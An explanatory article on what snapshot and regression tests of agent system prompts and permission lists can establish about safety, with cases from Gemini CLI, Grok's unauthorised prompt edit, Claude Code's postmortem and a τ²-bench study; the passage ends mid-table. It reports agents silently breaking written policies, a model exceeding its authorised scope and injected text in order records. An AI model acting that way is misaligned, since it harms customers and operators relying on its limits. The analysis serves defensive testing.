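# What regression tests on prompts and permission lists can guarantee about agent safety

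## What is being tested, and what would count as a guarantee?

A regression test is a test that developers rerun after each change to a piece of software to check whether something that held before still holds. Most regression tests cover ordinary code, but developers of LLM agents (large language models that act through tools, together with the software that runs them) also write them for the texts and lists that steer the agent. These include the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before any user's message; the tool definitions, which give each tool's name, description and argument format; and the permission list, which states what the agent may do, may not do, or may do only after approval. They usually sit in the same repository as the code, and a careless edit to any of them can change what the agent does with someone's money or files. It is harder to say what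 a passing test establishes about safety, which depends on where in the agent the tested text is used.

### How the agent works

An invented but ordinary example is an online shop's support agent with three tools: look_up_order, issue_refund and send_email. Its system prompt contains a rule against refunds above $200 without a manager's approval. Its permission list excludes shell commands, typed instructions that let a program do almost anything on a computer. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post from Amazon's cloud-computing company, AWS, also starts from a retail support agent that might exceed its refund limits.

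*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, which is the ordinary software around the model. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, says a harness needs a loop, an interface to tools, a way to manage what enters the model's limited context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions.

Now suppose a customer writes that a $240 coffee machine arrived broken, and asks for the money back.

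1. The harness assembles a prompt from the system prompt, the three tool definitions and the customer's message.
2. The model produces text. Here the text is a request, in a fixed format, to call look_up_order with the order number.
3. The harness checks the request against the permission list and, if the list allows the call, runs the code behind the tool.
4. The harness appends the order record to the prompt and sends everything to the model again.

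The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the customer instead of requesting a tool. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, where a single user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a request, and other software acts on it. The model receives a tool's definition but not the code behind it, so if the description of issue_refund is out of date, the model works from the outdated description. The software that runs the call is not always the developer's. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the call and usually return the result to the model before the developer's code receives anything.

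A safety rule can therefore be in the prompt, which the model reads, or in the permission list, which the harness reads. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, instructions in the prompt shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the harness allows. In the shop's agent, the ban on shell commands is in the permission list, but the $200 limit is only in the prompt. If the model requests a $240 refund without approval, nothing in the harness stops the payment.

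### Tests and oracles

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into an input, a program, an output and an oracle. The oracle is the rule that decides whether the output passes or fails. The other parts are usually easy to set up.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a partial function from what happened in a test to true or false, so on some runs it may give no verdict. The paper compares this oracle with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. The oracle "no refund above $200 without an approval in the log" is neither. It is unsound because it accepts a $190 refund that the shop did not owe, for a machine the customer never sent back. It is incomplete because it rejects a $240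 refund that the manager approved by phone. An oracle like this can still be useful, as long as nobody mistakes its verdict for the ground truth.

In regression testing, the oracle usually comes from the previous version. Barr and colleagues note that this implicitly assumes that whatever the old version did was right. Mughal and Bilal explain that oracles based on existing code catch later changes but miss bugs that are already present.

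Whether a regression test passes can depend on which source defines the correct result. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a requirement that limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the policy meant to enforce it permits a refund only when the amount is below 500. The policy therefore denies a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement allows. A regression test that uses the policy as its reference would pass on every run, while a test written from the requirement would fail at $500 on the first run.

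The reverse also happens. If the shop raises its limit to $250, the old oracle rejects a prompt that is now correct, and somebody has to decide that the test needs changing. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) reduces the oracle question to whether a given test should have passed or failed on a given revision, and acknowledges that engineers may disagree on the answer.

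What counts as a change also matters. The international software-testing standard, as reproduced by the testing company imbus, defines *regression testing* as covering modifications to the tested item "or to its operational environment". If an agent's model comes from an outside provider, the model is part of that environment, and the provider can change it without any change to the developer's files. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, illustrate this with an invented home assistant. The assistant used to switch on the lights when a user remarked that it was too dark to read. After an unannounced model update, it sometimes asked instead whether the user would like the reading lamp on. Tests that run only when someone edits the repository would not have run after that update.

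### Presence and absence of faults

A passing test usually leaves most cases untried. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The argument for this often-quoted conclusion covers only mechanisms that the tester treats as a black box, and Dijkstra's remedy was to look inside and reason from the structure.

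The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes exceptions to the slogan. If a function has few enough possible inputs, a developer can test them all, which is as good as a proof. If there are too many, the developer may be able to divide them into classes, prove that the function handles all inputs in a class the same way, and test one from each.

Much of what surrounds a model is small enough to test exhaustively. The shop's system prompt is one finite text, and comparing it character by character with the approved copy shows whether the two are identical. A list of three tool names is even smaller and can be checked the same way. Suppose the shop also adds a refund check to the harness that depends only on the amount and on whether a manager has approved. For amounts from one cent to $1,000, there are 100,000 × 2 = 200,000 cases, and a computer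 can run them all quickly.

The model, however, has far too many possible inputs to test, because customers can write anything. Trying each input once would not be enough anyway, as it would be for each pair in Dijkstra's multiplier, because the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. Hasan and colleagues cite evidence that this variation can persist even when developers choose low-randomness settings.

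### What a guarantee consists of

Even a complete check or a proof shows only that something conforms to a specification. According to the newsletter essay, formally proven code can still have bugs if the specification is wrong or rests on an assumption that fails in practice, such as that no other program is writing to the same file.

It is useful to treat a guarantee as having three parts: a claim C, a scope S and a set of assumptions A. The claim is the property that holds, the scope is the set of cases for which it holds, and the assumptions are whatever else must be true that the check did not establish. A guarantee then has the form "if A, then C(x) for every x in S". The claim can be probabilistic. For example, *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) includes an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state among the properties it collects for agents.

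Paraphrasing a guarantee can easily change its scope. AWS states that its policy enforcement applies to all tool traffic routed through its gateway, the service between the agent and its remote tools. An engineer who shortens this to "all tool traffic" promises much more than AWS does. Codex has a sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, but Bolin notes that it covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

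A modest guarantee for the shop might be that the harness refuses every shell command (claim) that the model requests through the tool interface (scope), provided that the tested permission list is the one in use and that no action bypasses the permission check (assumptions). Security engineers call the last assumption complete mediation. Without it, the guarantee would be false for any agent that had a second way of running commands.

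### Four claims about the same rule

When a developer reports that a safety rule "holds", the report can mean at least four things, here in rising order of strength.

1. **The text or list is as approved.** The prompt contains the $200 rule word for word, the tool list has the same three entries as before, and the permission list still excludes shell commands.
2. **The harness enforces it.** When the model requests a shell command, the harness refuses to run it, whatever the model's reasons.
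3. **The model behaves as intended.** Faced with the customer who wants $240 back, the model looks up the order and seeks a manager's approval before it requests any refund.
4. **The outcome is harmless.** The shop pays out only what it owes, and no customer receives another customer's address by email.

The claims are ordered by how much of the world each covers, but a broader claim can be true when a narrower one is false. A model may behave well under a prompt that somebody edited without approval, and a harness can prevent harm while the model misbehaves. The AWS post relies on the second possibility in recommending that developers treat the model as an untrusted actor and place the controls where its output becomes a tool call.

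Each step up the list requires further evidence. The shop can show that the $200 sentence is exactly as approved, but nothing in the harness enforces the limit. Obeying the sentence doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, because the model could grant two $190 refunds on the same order without breaking any written rule. Barke and Murali give a starker example, an email agent whose specification requires it to read a message from a sender and then reply. An agent that reads the message, leaks a password and then replies has met the specification, because nothing in it forbids leaking passwords.

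### What each kind of check examines

Five kinds of check compete for a developer's time, and they look at different material.

| Check | What it examines | Does the real model run? | In the shop's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot test | A text, compared with a stored, approved copy | No | The full system prompt |
| Tool-list assertion | The set of tools that the harness offers the model | No | Exactly look_up_order, issue_refund and send_email |
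| Policy linting | Prompts, tool definitions and permission lists, scanned for known faults | No | A refund rule that relies on facts no tool supplies |
| Behavioural evaluation | The actions and answers of the real model over many runs | Yes | Conversations with customers who press for $240 |
| Formal verification | A mathematical model of part of the system, in every case it covers | No | A refund policy written as logical conditions |

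The linting entry follows an example from Barke and Murali in which a prompt tells the agent to issue refunds, but no tool reports whether the returned item has arrived. Each file looks fine by itself, and a person or program can find the fault only by reading the files together.

Formal verification is probably the least familiar of the five. AWS describes an analysis tool that translates access policies into mathematical formulas and uses them to check all possible requests at once. In one example, a policy allows a refund only if the customer's tier is both Gold and Platinum. No customer can be both, so the policy can never allow anything, and the tool establishes this without trying any requests. The formulas cover the policy and the requests that might reach it, but not the language model.

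## What does a snapshot test of a system prompt establish?

A snapshot test of a system prompt checks the narrowest of the four claims, that the text is as approved. In many agents, the harness builds the system prompt from fragments chosen according to the model, the tools and the user's settings. An edit to one fragment can therefore change prompts that the developer was not thinking about. Version control records the edit but not its effect on the finished prompts, so the test compares those.

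### How the test works

Suppose the shop builds its prompt with a function that takes a language, a region and today's date. A snapshot test of that function works as follows.

1. The test calls the function with a fixed configuration, say English and the United States.
2. It masks values that change by themselves, such as dates and file paths, or supplies constants in their place.
3. It compares the result with the stored copy.
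4. If the texts differ, the test fails and displays the lines that changed.
5. A developer decides whether the change was intentional. If not, the developer corrects the code. If so, the developer runs a command that replaces the stored copy, and colleagues can review the new copy along with the rest of the edit.

Vitest's *Snapshot Testing*, a manual page for a JavaScript test tool, describes the comparison as character by character. The first run has no earlier result to compare against, so the tool saves whatever the function returned. Beck, in *Snapshot Testing*, calls the technique an automated version of copying the actual result and pasting it in as the expected one. If the shop's prompt has said $2,000 instead of $200 since the first day, the test will keep $2,000 as the expected amount.

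Deleting the stored copies has a similar effect. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues, 2026) notes that Jest, another popular tool, then saves new copies and verifies nothing. For shared build servers, *Understanding Snapshot Testing in Practice* (Cruz, 2024) recommends a Jest option with stricter rules for updates, and advises teams to leave every update to a developer who has looked at the change.

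Masking can also hide changes that matter. Suppose the shop's prompt includes a ticket number, and the developers silence the resulting failures by masking every number. The test would then pass even if $200 changed to $2,000. It is safer to supply a constant ticket number and compare the whole text, but constants can also leave text untested. *test: add model-specific snapshots for coreTools* (aishaneeshah, 2026), which covers a related test of tool definitions, fixed the operating system to Linux so that every computer would produce the same text. With that setting, the test never compares wording that appears only on Windows.

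### Gemini CLI's prompt tests

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has snapshot tests for its system prompt. The developer with the username NTaylorMullen (2026) rewrote that prompt for the newer Gemini 3 models in pull request 17263 of the project's GitHub repository, *feat(core): overhaul system prompt for rigor, integrity, and intent alignment*. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code.

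The new prompt organises the agent's work into research, strategy and execution. It separates requests for advice from requests for action, so that the agent doesn't modify files when the user only asked a question. Older models keep the old prompt, and the harness chooses the prompt based on the model. The pull request updated the stored copies to match the new structure and to confirm that the older models' prompt had stayed the same. According to an automated summary of an early version, a separate object passes the date, the platform and the temporary directory into the prompt, which makes it easier for a test to supply fixed values. The project merged the change on 7 February 2026.

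Three days later it merged a much smaller change. *chore(core): update activate_skill prompt verbiage to be more direct* (NTaylorMullen, 2026) changed "you can call the" to "call the" in the instructions for activating skills, which are packages of specialised guidance. This turned an option into an instruction. The edit required new stored copies, and NTaylorMullen also added a test for the new wording and deliberately left the older models' prompt unchanged.

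### What a pass proves

When a snapshot test passes, the claim it establishes is that the text the code produces, after any masking, is identical to the stored copy for each configuration tested. The scope is limited to those configurations. The assumptions are that the masked parts don't matter and that the agent in use runs the same code with the same fragments.

Within that scope, a snapshot test is exact and catches additions as well as deletions. If the shop only checks that the prompt contains the $200 sentence, the check still passes when somebody adds "Loyal customers are exempt from this limit" on the next line, but a snapshot test fails. The snapshot test also fails when somebody corrects a comma. Vitest recommends snapshots to guard against any change and targeted assertions where only particular properties matter.

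Snapshot tests often cover only a small share of the prompts a system can produce. Gemini CLI has different prompts for newer and older models, and test code for a proposed prompt-building module (Google, 2026) includes a component that depends on whether the agent is in interactive mode. Each independent on/off switch doubles the number of possible prompts. Ten switches give 2^10 = 1,024 prompts, of which a dozen snapshots cover about 1.2%.

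A computer could compare all 1,024 stored prompts quickly, but nobody would read them. At 2,000 words each, they would come to about two million words, and an edit to a shared fragment would change every prompt that contains it. This already happens on a small scale in Gemini CLI. NTaylorMullen's *refactor(core): remove memory tool instructions from Gemini 3 prompt* deleted one block of instructions and had to update several stored prompts.

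A careful choice of configurations helps. Six are enough to show every pair of the ten switches in all four combinations:

- In one configuration, all ten switches are off.
- In the other five, each switch is on exactly three times, with a different choice of three for each switch. There are exactly ten ways to choose three out of five, so ten switches fit.

One of the six snapshots has every switch off. Each switch is on in three of the other five, and no two switches are on in the same three. Any two switches are therefore both on in at least one snapshot, and each is on without the other in at least one. Because the snapshots cover every on/off combination of any two switches, they expose any change in wording that depends on one or two switches. They may miss the loss of the refund rule if it disappears only when three particular switches are on.

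The shop can combine the two methods for a rule that must appear in every prompt. People review six snapshots, and a program checks that all 1,024 prompts contain the $200 sentence.

### Snapshots of answers and tool calls

The same tools can store the model's answers or a trace (a record of the agent's steps, including its tool calls). Exact comparison suits prompts because ordinary code produces the same text every time it is given the same inputs, so a difference means that somebody changed the code, a prompt fragment or a library the code uses. It suits a model's answers less well because they vary between runs even when nothing has changed, and two differently worded answers can both be right.

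*Snapshot Tests Lie When Your Model Is Stochastic*, an opinion essay on tianpan.co, describes how snapshot tests of model output tend to go wrong. A provider makes a small update to its model, seventeen tests fail because the phrasing has shifted, and half the team regenerates the stored answers without reading them. The seventeen tests are an illustration, but the mechanism is plausible. Loosening the comparison reduces the failures, but a pass then shows only that the new answer resembles an old one by some measure. The essay recommends exact comparison for the code that assembles prompts and scored evaluations for what the model writes.

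Traces have the same problem. *agentsnap*, a package for the Rust programming language, stores traces and requires later ones to match them exactly. According to its documentation, the package neither tolerates random variation nor compares meaning, so a test fails if, for example, an output changes from 4 to "four".

The problem grows with the length of the trace. If an agent takes ten steps and each independently matches the stored step with probability 0.95, the whole trace matches with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60. The test then fails in about four runs out of ten even though the agent hasn't changed. Exact comparison works well with a scripted model, which returns prepared outputs, but such a test covers only the harness.

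### Text outside the test

The model reads much more than the system prompt that developers approved. Google's *Provide Context with GEMINI.md Files* explains that Gemini CLI looks for instruction files in several places, joins their contents and sends them to the model with every prompt. The agent can also add to this text. In an example from Google's *Manage context and memory*, the user asks the agent to save a server's address, and it writes the address to a memory file for use in later conversations.

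Claude Code works similarly. According to Anthropic, it loads users' instruction files and Claude's own notes at the start of every conversation. A snapshot test in the developer's repository can't cover these files, because users and agents write them later. It also can't cover text that an agent retrieves while it works. For example, the model in the shop's agent could receive the approved $200 rule along with an order record in which somebody has typed that the manager waived the limit.

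Google's *System Prompt Override (GEMINI_SYSTEM_MD)* describes a setting that lets users replace Gemini CLI's built-in prompt with their own file, as "a full replacement, not a merge". Every snapshot test in Google's repository can therefore pass while a user's agent runs without any of the tested instructions. Gemini CLI displays a symbol while the override is active, and users can export the built-in prompt to review its safety rules before replacing it. A company that uses the override needs a snapshot test of its own file.

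### The change to Grok's prompt

An operator can also change a prompt on a server after the build. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on X. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprinted the company's explanation that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The company said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated xAI's policies, and that whoever made it had circumvented the code review process for prompt changes.

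Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes a similar, earlier incident in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder attributed that to an employee who had pushed an unapproved change to the prompt.

A snapshot test at build time would have caught the May change only if the new text had gone through the build and its author had not also replaced the stored copy. If somebody edits the prompt on the live service, no build takes place, so the test does not run. A later run would still miss the edit, because it compares the repository's prompt with the repository's stored copy, and the live service is using neither.

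A comparison with the deployed text would have caught the change by either route. A monitor could read the prompt that the service actually sends to the model, compute a short fingerprint of it (a hash) and compare this with the fingerprint of the approved text. If it ran every five minutes, it would have raised an alarm by about 3:20. Two conditions matter here:

- The monitor has to read the prompt after the last point at which anybody can edit it. Where the prompt includes dates or user details, it has to check the fixed part separately.
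- People who can edit the prompt must not be able to replace the approved fingerprint or switch off the alarm on their own.

A stricter harness would block any prompt with an unknown fingerprint. This would prevent the harm instead of reporting it, but the service would stop whenever somebody forgot to register a legitimate change.

xAI promised additional checks on prompt changes and, as Engadget reports, a team to watch around the clock for problems with Grok's answers that automated systems miss. It also began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change. Outsiders could indeed read them, and Newsday quoted the instruction "You are extremely skeptical". Publication does not show that the live service uses the published text, however, so xAI would still need to make that comparison itself.

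### Approval by habit

Critics of snapshot testing object that it detects changes rather than errors, and that developers learn to approve the changes without reading them. Thoughtworks' *Snapshot testing only* (2020) criticised teams that relied on snapshots as their main tests, partly because this encouraged people to delete a failing snapshot and generate a new one. Vitest warns users against "blindly pressing u", the key that accepts all the new snapshots.

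There is some evidence from ordinary software, mostly the visible parts of websites and apps, that developers ignore problems in snapshot tests or update the snapshots without thought. Fujita and colleagues surveyed 60 developers with experience of snapshot testing. When asked an open question about difficulties, 28.3% mentioned that results were hard to review, and 16.7% that it was easy to ignore problems or update snapshots by accident. One respondent wrote that large snapshots end up "ignored or updated without thought". The survey shows that this happens but not how common it is, because only about 5% of the invited developers gave a valid response and the percentages count only people who raised a complaint unprompted.

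Cruz examined 21,910 automated runs on build servers in open-source projects. Of these, 6,402 failed, including 1,129 that failed because of a snapshot (about 5% of all runs and 18% of failures). Cruz had expected more snapshot failures, since practitioners often complain that snapshots break easily, and suggests that developers may be working carefully or may be resolving mismatches on their own computers first. The low number is little evidence against habitual approval, because a developer who updates a snapshot without reading it also leaves a passing test on the server.

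Snapshot tests find faults that other tests miss. Fujita and colleagues used a program to plant small faults in the code of 51 projects. The projects' other tests detected a median of 28.8% of the faults, and adding the snapshot tests raised the median to 36.5%. But the study counted a fault as detected when a test failed. It didn't measure whether a person would look at the difference and reject it, which is the step that the critics doubt.

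The best reply to the critics is that without the test, reviewers might never see the changed text. If a developer edits code that joins fragments, the resulting sentence appears in no source file, but the stored copy shows it to a reviewer. Of the 50 practitioner texts that Cruz reviewed, 13 recommended using snapshots in code review, and one described a team that had become stricter about asking what had changed and why. Prompts seem better suited to this than web pages because the difference is usually in plain English, and a reviewer can see at once that "you can call the" has become "call the".

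Habit also matters less when developers expect no difference. NTaylorMullen's overhaul moved the code that produced the older models' prompt to another file and was supposed to leave the prompt unchanged. Matching snapshots confirm that the prompt stayed the same in the tested configurations, without anyone having to approve a change.

When someone edits a prompt intentionally, the test requires them to replace the snapshot file, but it can't ensure that anyone reads the new one. Teams can make that more likely by keeping snapshots small and requiring a second person to approve new copies. tianpan.co suggests counting how many snapshots of model outputs a team has regenerated in the past ninety days without a meaningful explanation, and the same count would work for prompts. If the number is high, a passing test shows little more than that the prompt matches the last saved copy.

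Even an attentive reviewer can judge only the wording of a prompt change. While the Gemini CLI overhaul was under review, a colleague ran the project's behavioural evaluations on it and reported that some existing ones might no longer be passing three times out of three, which nobody could have learned by comparing the old and new prompts.

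## Does an approved prompt make the model behave as the prompt says?

When a snapshot test passes, the shop knows that its code produces the approved text. To conclude that the agent will seek a manager's approval before refunding $240, the shop must also assume that the model will follow that text as intended. This assumption can fail because the model changes while the prompt stays the same, because an edit has unforeseen effects, or because the model breaks a rule plainly stated in the prompt.

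### Identical inputs, different outputs

Even a single version of a model can respond differently to the same input from run to run. A model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one, usually by a random draw that favours high scores. One different token can lead to a different action. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a support agent with refund tools. Given the same message, it might ask a clarifying question in one run, check the customer's account in another and recommend escalation in a third.

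Developers who want repeatable tests often set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the draw, to zero. The software then always takes the token with the highest score. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists regression suites among the tools that rely on this to produce one output per prompt. In practice the outputs still differ, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the difference to rounding and server load:

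1. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions matters. On a computer, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1.
2. A provider's server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds up the numbers for each request.
3. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same prompt can receive slightly different scores at different moments.
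4. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one comes out on top, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that token.

The lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an openly available Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical.

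This repeatability makes the model slower. In the lab's test on a smaller model, the same work took 42 seconds instead of 26, or 62% longer. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), another team later reduced the slowdown to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes limiting it to requests that need repeatable output. A developer who rents a model from a provider usually can't control any of this.

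Even a perfectly repeatable model would repeat itself only if the input were identical, and customers rarely phrase a complaint in the same words. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports how ten models, in 23 configurations, rated moral dilemmas when the form of the question varied. In the median configuration, about 90% of the variation in ratings between forms came from the form itself, and about 10% from random differences between repeats. Rating dilemmas is very different from issuing refunds, but the result suggests that the shop would learn more from fifty differently worded test conversations than from fifty repeats of one.

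### A new model under an old prompt

The same prompt can produce much larger differences between model versions than between runs of one version. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave twenty models the same prompt and the same 24 conference papers to review. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 82% of the papers it reviewed on the accept side. Opus 5.5, released in September, did so for 12%, and human reviewers for 31%. Rerunning each of the two models moved only one paper between the accept and reject sides, so chance can't explain the gap. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the newer version's accept share was 52 percentage points lower than the older version's.

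Guo also put the desired result in the prompt, telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted and that roughly the top 30% should receive a rating of 3 or 4. Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% of the papers, and Opus 5.5 still accepted 12%. A quota is hard to meet when a model sees one paper at a time, but a support agent also sees one customer at a time. Someone approving that prompt would have learned little from the 30% figure about what either model would do.

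Behaviour that matters for safety can change between model versions, sometimes for the better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

Better instruction-following can also cause problems. *Prompt Migration* (2025) quotes a warning from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 guide that prompts written for other models may not work immediately, because the new model follows instructions more closely and "implicit rules are no longer being as strongly inferred". Suppose an older model treated two $190 refunds on one order as a $380 refund and asked for approval. The shop's prompt never mentions totals, so a more literal model might issue both without asking.

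As a precaution, developers can request a fixed version of the model, but this works only until the provider retires that version. *AI Assurance* (2026) reports that providers do so within 12 to 18 months of general release. It recommends treating a move to a new model as a separate release and revalidating every prompt.

A fixed version can also behave differently from one month to the next. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* compares matched runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from June and August 2026, with the same model identifier and the same request format. Between the two dates:

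- At the low reasoning setting, the model went from reasoning before its answer in 59% of runs to never doing so.
- One measure of bias, which concerned the order of the answer options, roughly halved. Another stayed the same to three decimal places.
- The model began to refuse two questions about veterinary dilemmas.

Anthropic promises in its documentation not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model identifier. It says the software around the model, including the safety classifiers, may change, and that these changes produce "minor differences". The data don't show which part changed. The new refusals are the most worrying result for an agent's developer, because what a model refuses is often part of the safety case for using it.

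*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a similar but weaker observation. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the provider silently changed its infrastructure. But the study used a small set of prompts checked by hand, so ordinary variation between runs explains the result at least as well.

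### The length limit in Claude Code

Developers can also change an agent's behaviour by accident when they edit the prompt on purpose. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem of 23 April 2026, describes a case in detail. Users had complained for about six weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes:

- **4 March:** Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the interface appear frozen. Its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Users preferred the old default, and the company restored it on 7 April.
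- **26 March:** An update was supposed to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and made odd choices of tools. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- **16 April:** Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt, and removed it on 20 April.

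The changes reached different users at different times, so they looked like one broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic's internal use and evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. The first two changes did not alter the system prompt, so a snapshot test of the prompt would have passed even though each made the agent worse.

Anthropic added the length limit to the prompt because its new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write a lot, which helped on hard problems but used more tokens. The instruction was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks, saw no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released it with the model.

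While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length limit in its next release. It attributes the harm to the limit "in combination with other prompt changes".

This edit reduced coding quality, not safety, but an edit that weakened a safety rule could get through in the same way. A snapshot test would have shown the new line, and a reviewer would have seen a reasonable request for brevity, with nothing to suggest that the model would write worse code. The evaluations passed because they did not include the one that showed the drop. Even with that evaluation, detecting a 3% drop takes many runs. If the shop told its agent to keep replies under 50 words, the agent might stop asking whether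 a manager had approved the refund, and no reviewer could rule that out by reading the instruction.

Anthropic changed its process in several ways:

- It will run a broad suite of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.
- It will continue the ablations, and it has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- It will limit changes meant for one model to that model.
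- Any change that might reduce intelligence will get a waiting period, a broader set of evaluations and a gradual release.
- More of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code instead of a version for testing new features.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites a Reddit user who said that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after the announced removal. The user quotes the phrase "short and concise", which is not part of the removed line, so the announcement and the user's report can both be true.

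### Edits that affect other rules

Interactions with "other prompt changes" are a general problem for reviewers because they usually see one edit at a time. In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) studied these interactions in an earlier version of Claude Code's prompt. Mason split the prompt into 56 blocks, identified 22 that could be removed without breaking tools or security rules, and wrote an adherence test for each of the 22. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and the English prompt, removing any of the 22 lowered average adherence.

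Removing a rule against giving time estimates had the largest effect, lowering average adherence by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model had only gone from always obeying that rule to never obeying it, the average over 22 tests would have fallen by 1/22, or about 0.05. The model must therefore also have followed some of the remaining, unedited rules less well.

Removing blocks one at a time can't show which combinations matter. The 22 blocks form 231 pairs, and Mason covered these with a small set of configurations, chosen in much the same way as the six snapshots for ten switches.

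Translation changed the pattern. In Spanish, removing most of the blocks improved Haiku's adherence, as if the instructions had been interfering with each other. One instruction, about which tools to avoid while committing code, scored 1.00 with Haiku in English and 0.00 in Mandarin, while Gemini Flash 2.0 scored 0.00 in English and 1.00 in Mandarin. When Mason rewrote the instruction from commands into a list of what was disabled and what was required, Haiku's Mandarin score rose to 1.00.

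These experiments were small. Mason ran each test three times, and for some tests the model scored its own answers. Still, the results are a warning for the shop, because its prompt-building function takes a language as input. A translator can confirm that the Spanish prompt means the same as the English one, and a snapshot test can then catch any change to it, but neither shows that the model will follow the refund rule as often in Spanish as in English.

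### Rules that the model breaks silently

An agent sometimes breaks a clearly written rule even though neither the model nor the prompt has changed. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) measured this in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The agent receives the airline's policy as text and has tools for changing bookings. The tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. If the agent asks to cancel a booking that isn't eligible for cancellation, the tool cancels it and reports no error. The shop's issue_refund tool doesn't enforce the $200 limit either.

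The benchmark scores a run by comparing the final database with the correct one. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, succeeded in 74 of 250 runs (29.6%). Silent failures, in which the database ended up wrong although no tool returned an error, made up 78% of failures. If that share applies to these 250 runs, about 137 (55%) failed silently. Some silent failures may be omissions or mistakes rather than policy breaches, so 55% is not the rate at which the agent broke the rules.

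Reddy and colleagues then added four checks, called gates, between the model and the tools. A gate is a short piece of ordinary code that receives the tool's name, the call's arguments and the current state of the database, and either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. A rejected call leaves the booking unchanged, and the model can try something else. The gates rejected at least one call in 83 of 250 runs with GPT-4o-mini and in 43 of 250 with the stronger GPT-5.2.

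Checking the calls before they ran raised the number of successful tasks:

| Model | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74 of 250 (29.6%) | 105 of 250 (42.0%) |
| GPT-4o-mini, repeated with new random seeds | 231 of 750 (30.8%) | 323 of 750 (43.1%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 153 of 250 (61.2%) | 179 of 250 (71.6%) |

The GPT-4o-mini result is solid for this benchmark, since it held up in a repetition three times the size and most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The GPT-5.2 result is less certain because Reddy and colleagues did not repeat it, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.4 points to one of 20.8. Both models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a current model breaks such rules.

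The gates themselves were of very uneven quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each rejected call with the correct solution of the task, pooling several sets of runs:

| Gate | Rejections | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|
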